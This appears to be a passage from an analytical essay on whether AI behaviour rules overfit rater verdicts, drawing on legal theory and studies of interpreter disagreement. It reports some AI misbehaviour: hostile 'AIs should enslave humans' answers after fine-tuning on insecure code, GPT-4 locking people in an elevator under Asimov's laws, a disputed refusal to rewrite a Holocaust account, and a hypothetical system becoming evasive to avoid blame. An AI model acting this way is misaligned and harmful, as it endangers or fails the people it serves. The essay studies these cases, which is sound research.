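Statisticians use the term concept drift for any change over time in what a model has to predict. They can respond by giving recent data more weight or by refitting the model at intervals. Some also try to identify the cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), for example, is about detecting drift that a model itself produces. A developer who used such methods might learn that the preferred strictness rose from 0.3 to 0.6 and that the rule caused the rise, but would still not know whether people's judgment had improved.

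People might have become stricter because the refusals made them think for the first time about someone hiding from a violent relative. The new verdicts would then correct a mistake in the original 0.3. But people might instead have become so used to refusals that they stopped noticing the adoptees and patients whom the system turned away. In that case their judgment has been corrupted, and the developer should go back to 0.3. A method that uses only the numbers can't distinguish these cases, because the numbers are the same in both.

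The same problem arises when a whole society's moral views change. Someone who kept refitting a rule about marriage to prevailing opinion from Kant's time to the present would have replaced the husband's authority with equality. Most people now regard that change as a correction, but the method would have followed a change from equality to authority just as closely. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. It suggests that AI systems could take part in changes to a society's moral views, with users and systems reinforcing each other's views, though its evidence concerns only the advice and not any change in society.

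An average can also change when nobody has changed their mind. If older people prefer a strictness of 0.2 and younger people prefer 0.6, the average rises from 0.3 to 0.4 when the share of younger people grows from a quarter to a half. A developer can detect this by following the same people over time. The developer would then know that nobody had corrected or corrupted their own view, but still wouldn't know which generation was right.

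The closest equivalent to checking a scale with an object of known mass is checking raters' verdicts on cases that almost nobody doubts, such as refusing to help a user find someone they say they plan to kill. If raters began to get these cases wrong, the developer would have good reason to distrust their other verdicts. But raters can keep getting them right while their judgment of harder cases gets worse. A verdict that almost nobody doubts can also be wrong, since Kant's neighbors would have put a husband's authority over his wife in that group.

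### Reasons, reversals and independent panels

Defenders of the analogy can reply that a developer has evidence besides the verdicts. The developer can record people's reasons for changing their minds, see whether they change back, and ask people whom the rule hasn't influenced.

Recorded reasons are weaker evidence than they seem, because they may not be what changed the verdict. In a third study, Landes and colleagues gave 663 people a selfish recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. The recommendation without reasons moved judgments about 7 points toward selfishness, and adding good reasons did not increase the effect. *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, likewise found that giving reasons did not make people accept advice more readily, whether it came from a chatbot or a human.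 A rater who repeats the system's argument may therefore have followed its recommendation without being persuaded by the argument.

The absurd reasons, however, moved judgments about 7 points away from the recommendation. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice if it seems good enough. A developer could test a proposed rule in the same way, by showing it to some raters with its justification and to others without. If both groups changed their verdicts equally, the justification probably had little to do with the change. It could still be a good argument, but the developer would have to assess it on its merits and not count the raters' agreement as support.

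Reversals are informative if they depend on what people have heard. The developer could give one group the case for a strict rule and then the case for a lenient one, and reverse the order for a second group. If each group agreed with whichever case it heard last, neither group's final verdicts would deserve much confidence. If both groups reached the same verdicts, those verdicts would at least not depend on the order. Persistence alone shows much less, because the effects of a chance influence can also last. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, people were randomly assigned to one of two chatbots, and the effects of both were still present two weeks later.

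Independent panels are best at showing that a rule has had an influence. In the strictness example, a panel without the rule would prefer 0.3 on average, and a panel living with it 0.6. With 50 people in each panel and a standard deviation of 0.2 between individuals, the margin of error for this 0.3 difference is only about 0.08. But the panel without the rule isn't necessarily right. Its members may lack experience that the others have gained, or they may share an old prejudice that the others have overcome.

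Such panels will also be hard to find once most people use AI systems. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. People who avoid these systems may also differ from users in other ways. A developer could instead introduce a new rule for a random half of users and compare the two halves. This would show the effect of the new rule, but not of earlier rules that had applied to both halves.

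Several panels could also deliberate separately. Agreement between them would be better evidence than agreement within one panel, but perhaps not by much. If each panel were equally likely to settle on legal claims or reasonable acceptance, three panels would all choose the same principle by chance 25% of the time, and six would do so about 3% of the time. Disagreement between panels would also be hard to interpret. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) reports simulations of communities in which each member was certain to reach an equilibrium individually. The communities rarely converged on a small number of equilibria, so panels might well disagree even if nothing had corrupted any of them.

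Combining the three kinds of evidence could in principle help a lot. Suppose a developer initially thinks correction and corruption are equally likely, and each of three independent signs appears after 80% of corrections and 40% of corruptions. If all three signs appear, the probability of a correction rises to 89%. But the signs may not be independent, since one persuasive system could affect the reasons people give, how stable their verdicts are and what each panel concludes. The 80% and 40% figures would also be hard to estimate, because someone would have to sort past changes of opinion into corrections and corruptions, and people who disagree about the present case may disagree about those too.

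Some reasons, however, depend on facts that a developer can check without settling the moral question. If raters say they became stricter because stalkers often pose as relatives, the developer can find out how often that happens. If it is rare, the raters changed their verdicts because of a false belief, and the developer should correct the belief and ask them again. If it is common, the raters based their new verdicts on something they had overlooked before. But if they say only that privacy now matters more to them than reuniting families, the developer has no similar fact to check.

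## How a rule's meaning depends on its interpreter

A rule can start producing different answers even when nobody has changed its wording or their own verdicts, because a different person or model is reading it. This can't happen to a fitted curve. Once someone has calculated the coefficients of the degree-five polynomial, it gives −24.5 at x = 7 no matter who does the arithmetic. A sentence gives no answer until an interpreter applies it to a case. If t is the text of a rule, R the interpreter and x the case, the decision is

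R(t, x),

so the share of wrong decisions depends on R as well as on t. The short rule about finding people might be wrong in 5% of cases when one model applies "could reasonably accept" and in 15% when another does. A developer who tries a rule on held-out cases is therefore testing a pair, the text together with its interpreter. The text has no error rate of its own, so anyone who calls it overfitted has to say who is reading it.

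### Vehicles in the park

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars but is less clear about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes. Hart concludes that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where someone has to decide whether the word applies. Logic can't make that decision, because someone must first decide whether roller skates are vehicles before deducing whether the rule forbids them.

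Hart also describes a bad way to decide. A judge thinks of a standard vehicle, notices that it runs on land, carries a person and propels itself, and treats those features as the definition. The judge must then ban an electric toy car and admit bicycles, whatever the consequences for the park. This resembles overfitting because it turns incidental features of one familiar example into requirements. The judge, not the drafter, makes this mistake, so writing a short rule like this one doesn't prevent it.

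Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the core depends on what a rule is for. In his view, cars seem an easy case only because any likely purpose of the rule, such as quiet or the safety of pedestrians, would exclude them. He imagined residents who want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, points out that the truck would plainly count as a vehicle in ordinary talk, so Fuller's example challenges the idea that language fixes a core at all.

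Fuller's other example is a law that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. Police arrest a passenger who dozed off upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., and a man who had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but hadn't yet fallen asleep. Read literally, the law applies only to the passenger. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined only the man with the blanket would be unfaithful to the law, and clearly thinks not.

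If Hart is right, developers can rely on a rule's words in all but the doubtful cases, whereas Fuller's view implies that even easy decisions depend on how well the interpreter understands the rule's purpose. On either view, a rule differs from an equation because its meaning depends at least partly on who interprets it. Developers can measure how much by comparing how several interpreters apply the same text.

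### Reading an exception by its purpose

The long version of the rule about finding people has six exceptions, one for each case the developer collected. A literal interpreter applies each exception as written. A purposive interpreter, following Fuller, assumes the rule is meant to protect people from dangerous or unwelcome contact and treats the exceptions as examples of when contact is acceptable. The table shows how the two might handle four new requests, assuming raters would give the verdicts in the second column.

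| New request | Verdict | Long version, read literally | Long version, read by purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ex-partner's workplace | Refuse | Help | Refuse |
| An estranged cousin who might donate a kidney | Help | Refuse | Help |
| A brother, as marrow donor, whom the user once beat | Refuse | Help | Refuse |
| A former boss who owes the user wages | Help | Refuse | Help |

The two interpreters read the same text, but the literal one gets all four wrong and the purposive one gets all four right. The purposive interpreter doesn't treat "brother" and "marrow" as requirements, and doesn't extend the odd gap in the fourth exception, which excludes only the ex-partner's new address. A rule whose text looks badly overfitted may do little harm when such an interpreter applies it.

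An interpreter that disregards strange exceptions when they rest on mistakes may also disregard some that are strange but correct. Suppose a rule has twelve exceptions, four of which are based on mistaken verdicts. A literal interpreter follows all twelve and so makes four errors. An interpreter that rejects 80% of the mistaken exceptions and 10% of the sound ones makes 1.6 errors on average. If it instead rejected 40% of the sound ones, it would average four errors, the same as the literal interpreter.

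An interpreter who gives heavy weight to a rule's purpose might discount the exception for process servers, because it conflicts with a purpose of preventing unwelcome contact. If raters were right to approve of helping the process server, that interpreter would be undoing a correct amendment. The developer could add more words, but the interpreter might discount those too.

### Why tuned prompts may overfit little

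Research on prompts, the texts that tell a model what to do, gives some evidence that a capable interpreter limits overfitting. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examines why a prompt tuned on one set of examples can still work well on new ones. The researchers used CLIP, a model that classifies an image by finding the closest match among several descriptions. To imitate an overeager prompt engineer, their search built each description one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it could try all 49,408 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary and keep the one that gave the fewest errors on the training images.

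Despite this effort to fit the training images, the prompts did nearly as well on new ones. With ten categories of image, the error rate was 2.3% on the training images and 2.8% on new ones. With a hundred categories, the rates were 14.2% and 18.0%.

In another test, the team replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones. The prompts couldn't memorize the false labels, as a model with enough capacity would have, and their accuracy fell on both the training images and new ones. This is likely because a prompt can only select among distinctions that CLIP already makes, and none of those matches random labels.

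Akinwande and colleagues explain the small gap with Wilson's weighted version of the finite-class guarantee, in which −ln P(t) replaces ln|H|. They set the weight P(t) of each text before anyone looks at the examples, by multiplying the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. Natural English therefore has a much higher P(t) than a random string of the same length.

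Consider a rule of 60 tokens, with n = 5,000 verdicts and δ = 0.05. If each token adds an average of 2 to −ln P(t), which corresponds to a probability of about 14% per token, −ln P(t) is 120. Since ln(1/δ) is about 3, the added term is √((120 + 3)/(2 × 5,000)), or about 0.11. If 50,000 tokens were equally likely at each position, each token would add 10.8, −ln P(t) would be 649, and the added term would be about 0.26. The formula that Akinwande and colleagues use has a few extra terms and gives 0.12 instead of 0.11.

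The formula's added term is also smaller for shorter rules. At 2 nats per token and with 1,000 verdicts, it is 0.12 for the short version of the rule about finding people, which has about 12 tokens, and 0.32 for the long version, which has about 100. With only 50 verdicts, the added term for a 60-token rule is above 1, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any error rate.

The guarantee still requires independent cases, so it doesn't cover a collection of hard cases. It also requires a fixed interpreter, because it depends on the number of texts a drafter might have written and treats the effect of each text as given. Akinwande and colleagues add that the model must not have learned from the examples used to tune the prompt. A developer whose hard cases have appeared online may not be able to rule that out. Akinwande and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis can't explain why CLIP is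 a good interpreter.

The prompts did overfit when the search had few examples. With only 20 images per category, the prompts for the ten-category task misclassified 2.0% of the training images and 13.8% of new ones, and those for the hundred-category task misclassified 15.6% and 36.7%. Developers who revise a rule using a few dozen verdicts are closer to this case than to the one with thousands of images.

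Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) report in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* that the earlier guarantee is uninformative with fewer than about 1,000 examples. They got a tighter one by giving the language model a sentence about the task before it assigned probabilities to prompts. They then tuned prompts that asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech. Tuning for accuracy alone produced a long question about hatred toward groups defined by race, religion and so on, "with the intent to cause harm or marginalize". This prompt was wrong on 8.7% of the training examples and 14.1% of the test examples. Tuning for the guarantee produced "Is this hate speech?", which was wrong on 13.1% of the training examples and 11.2% of the test examples.

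The long question seems to have fitted details of its training examples, much like the long version of the rule about finding people. But the experiment was small, and the search tried each prompt on at most 160 examples. An untuned, handwritten question was wrong on 17.5% or 20% of the training examples, depending on the run, but on only 14.5% of the test examples. Chance could therefore account for a difference of three points between the tuned prompts. Even the tighter guarantee was only that the short question would be wrong less than 47% of the time.

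The question "Is this hate speech?" works because Gemini has already learned in detail what people call hate speech. The question's five or so tokens are simple only for an interpreter that can supply the rest of the meaning. The phrase "could reasonably accept" likewise leaves nearly all the content of the short rule to the interpreter. A preference for short rules therefore moves much of the complexity into the interpreter, where a token count doesn't capture it.

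### The same text with different interpreters

If interpreters supply much of a rule's content, their disagreements matter. A study by He and colleagues measured these disagreements using 56 rules adapted from principles published in 2023 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They asked five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families whether chatbots' responses in real conversations with people complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about equal treatment and one about wanting only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

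Any two models disagree less often than these figures suggest, because a single dissenter is enough to break unanimity. If each of five models independently departed from the usual answer 13% of the time, they would fail to be unanimous in half of all cases. To reach 85%, each would have to depart from it about 32% of the time, which is still a high rate. Some of the disagreement may also come from applying a rule where it has little relevance. For example, it isn't obvious whether a recipe complies with a rule that responses must clearly recognize a right to equality.

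He and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to tell the models how to interpret the rules, using twelve strategies based on legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly or reading it in light of its purpose. They tested this on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. For all five, giving no strategy produced the most disagreement or close to it, but the strategies that helped varied from rule to rule.

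The other remedy was to reword the rules. A single model, prompted with each of the twelve strategies, served as the twelve interpreters. Entropy measured their disagreement, from 0 when they all agreed to 1 when they split evenly. Before the rewording, a rule about minimizing threats to humanity had an average entropy of 0.413 over 5,000 new conversations, about what one dissenter in twelve produces. After the rewording, the average was 0.033.

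Agreement among interpreters doesn't show that a rule is right. One wording of a rule about torture required responses to oppose it, while the other only forbade promoting or condoning it. A chatbot that stays silent about torture complies with the second wording but perhaps not the first. Most of the seven people who checked the selected rewordings saw no substantial change of meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent. A rewording can make interpretations more consistent by dropping the part of a rule that was hard to apply, and that may have been the important part.

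In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for disagreement on a larger scale. They had AI models write more than 300,000 requests, each forcing a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered, and another model scored how strongly each answer favored each value. The answers differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

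Five of the models came from OpenAI and were supposed to follow the same Model Spec. To check whether they did, Zhang and colleagues gave three judge models the full text of the Model Spec, a request and an answer. A majority of the judges approved of all five models' answers for 76% of requests drawn at random from the collection, but for 18% of requests on which the OpenAI models strongly disagreed. The share of requests for which all five answers failed was 1.1% in the random sample and 5.1% where the models strongly disagreed.

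Zhang and colleagues take failures by all five models as a sign of a fault in the text. If five very different answers all violate a rule, perhaps no answer could satisfy it. That is plausible, but differences between models don't by themselves show that the text is ambiguous. Two models may understand a rule the same way but differ in how well their training taught them to follow it.

The judges' disagreements are better evidence of differences in interpretation, because all three had the same text and the same answers. Over 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 in 35.5%. On average, two judges agreed about 72% of the time, compared with about 52% if they had flagged answers at random at these rates. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.42, which means the judges achieved 42% of the possible improvement over chance and counts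 as moderate agreement.

In one case, a user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided it. o3 rated the response compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a violation because omitting well-established theories made the curriculum less accurate. Both are reasonable readings of a requirement to be factual, and more verdicts on other cases might not settle which one the drafters meant.

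The study deliberately used requests that set values against each other, so interpreters probably agree more often about ordinary requests. But the choice of judge could still easily mislead a developer, because switching from o3 to Claude 4 Sonnet would have raised the apparent rate of violations by more than 12 percentage points even though the rule and the answers stayed the same.

A single interpreter can also reach different decisions under the same rule. As Caputo notes, AI companies usually build some randomness into a model's choice of words, so a model may decide the same case differently the second time. Small changes in the facts can matter too. He and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was operating an elevator under Asimov's Three Laws, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. During a supposed virus lockdown, a couple asked to go to the lobby, and GPT-4 locked them in the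 elevator to keep them safe. When told that some time had passed, it let them out because confining them any longer might do more harm than good.

### When a new model reads an old rule

Companies regularly replace their models, and each replacement is a new interpreter. Suppose a rule and the current model give the wrong decision in 5% of cases, and a newer model applies the same rule but decides 10% of cases differently. If every decision is either to help or to refuse, the new error rate could be anywhere from 5%, if the new model corrects all the old errors and makes an equal number of new ones, to 15%, if it corrects none.

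The old test results can't show where in that range the new pair falls, but the developer can start by running both models on the same 20,000 recent requests, which requires no human verdicts. If the models differ on 2,000 requests, the developer can then collect human verdicts on a random 200 of those. If raters side with the old model on 120 and the new one on 80, the error rate has risen by 10% × (120 − 80)/200, or 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. If the 200 requests were drawn from all 20,000 instead, the margin would be about 4.4 points, because the models agree on most requests.

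This method still requires someone to notice that the interpreter has changed. A business that writes instructions for another company's model may see different decisions about process servers even though it hasn't edited those instructions. Courts have a similar problem when new judges replace old ones. He and colleagues point out that legal systems limit the effect by binding judges to earlier decisions and letting higher courts review their interpretations, and that AI training mostly lacks equivalents.

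### Rules trained into a model

In the examples so far, the interpreter had the text available when it made a decision, but companies also use rules during training. He et al. describe Anthropic's constitutional AI method, in which a model criticizes its own draft answers in light of a randomly chosen principle and rewrites them. The company trains a model on the rewritten answers. A model then judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and the company uses those judgments for further training. The finished model can answer requests without being shown the principles.

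With this method, the interpreter's decisions during training become part of the finished model. If the critiquing model took "brother" literally, rewording the exception changes nothing until the company retrains the model. He and colleagues suggest that different starting models trained on the same principles could behave significantly differently. The guarantee for prompts doesn't apply here, because it depends on the number of possible texts, while training adjusts an enormous number of parameters.

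Training on a narrow kind of behavior can also have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it selected questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, such as claims that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

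The comparison suggests that GPT-4o learned something about what kind of assistant would write such code for an unsuspecting user, as well as how to write it. The experiment used examples of bad behavior instead of a written rule, so it doesn't show how often a narrow rule has broad effects. But it shows that a model can learn far more from a set of examples than the subject they share.

The long version of the rule about finding people could go wrong in the same way. A system trained to refuse everyone except the people on a list might learn when contact is safe, or it might learn to put avoiding blame ahead of users' needs and become evasive about medical or legal questions too. Both lessons fit the six original cases, and held-out cases about finding people might not distinguish them. A developer could detect the second lesson only by testing the system on subjects the rule doesn't cover.

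### What developers tell the interpreter

Anthropic and OpenAI both give their models guidance on how to interpret rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favors "good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct any rule the company might have written, and to act well where such a rule would have failed. Anthropic says elsewhere that specific rules can make behavior more predictable and easier to test, but can lead to bad outcomes in unanticipated situations or when a model follows them too rigidly. It keeps a few "hard constraints" for cases where the stakes are especially high.

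According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and when instructions conflict, the model should "prioritize the letter and spirit of higher-authority instructions". That works when letter and spirit agree, but they conflict in Fuller's example of a law against sleeping in railway stations. The letter of the law covers a passenger who dozes off while waiting for a train, while its spirit covers a man who has settled down with a blanket but is still awake.

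Such guidance against applying exceptions mechanically reduces the risk from badly drafted ones. But models have to interpret the guidance too, and models told to use judgment can still disagree. In one case that Zhang and colleagues describe, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the refusal complied with the Model Spec, citing a passage that lets an assistant politely push back, as a conscientious employee would. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the refusal violated the spec, citing a different passage that lets users have their own material transformed.

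### Whether the pair can be overfitted

Defenders of the analogy can accept all this and apply the charge of overfitting to the text and its interpreter as a pair. For a fixed interpreter, R(t, x) is a definite output for each case, so one can count errors on old and new cases as with any fitted curve. With the literal interpreter, the long version matches all five clear verdicts in the original set but fails on all four new requests in the table, so that pair is overfitted. With the purposive interpreter, it matches the same five verdicts and gets the four new requests right, so on this evidence that pair is not overfitted.

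This reply mostly succeeds, but it means that a critic can't diagnose overfitting by counting the exceptions in a rule's text. It also means that a developer can cause overfitting without changing the text, by adjusting the interpreter until the text and interpreter together match the verdicts. Suppose a developer can choose among five models and twelve interpretive strategies, as many as He and colleagues used. Picking the best of the 60 combinations on 50 held-out cases raises the guarantee's added term from 0.17 to 0.27, even if the text stays the same.

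A text can also fit one interpreter too closely. Akinwande and colleagues found prompts that classified new images well but often weren't coherent English. Favoring text to which a language model assigned high probability didn't make the prompts much more coherent. Such a prompt generalizes to new cases but probably not to new interpreters, and a person couldn't use it.

A similar problem could affect real amendments. When OpenAI's automated method scored proposed wordings after the 2025 survey, each score depended on both the wording and the one reasoning model that applied it. The systems people use may interpret the wording differently, and so may members of the public who read it to learn how those systems should behave.

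Developers can guard against this by holding out interpreters as well as cases. They could draft a rule using two models, then test it with a third model and a few people who took no part in the drafting. This would reveal wordings that only work for the original interpreters. The test wouldn't provide anything like the statistical guarantee, because a few available models aren't a random sample of the models that companies will build later. A held-out interpreter may also share the raters' biases. If all the models have learned from human writing to defer to officials, they will agree with one another and with the raters about the process server, whether or not the raters are right.

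A developer also needs to know how much the text contributes to a successful pair of text and interpreter. The purposive interpreter might have given the same answers after reading only the original one-sentence ban, in which case the six exceptions did nothing. The developer can test this by removing one exception at a time and having the same interpreter decide 1,000 new requests with and without it. If removing the exception for marrow patients changes only decisions about brothers and marrow, the interpreter treats the exception as a patch, and any error in the original verdict stays confined to a few cases. If removing it also changes decisions about kidneys, cousins and urgent medical messages, the interpreter has drawn a general principle from it. The exception then helps many users if the verdict behind it was right, but if the verdict was wrong, a good interpreter has spread the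 mistake to cases that a literal one would have left alone.
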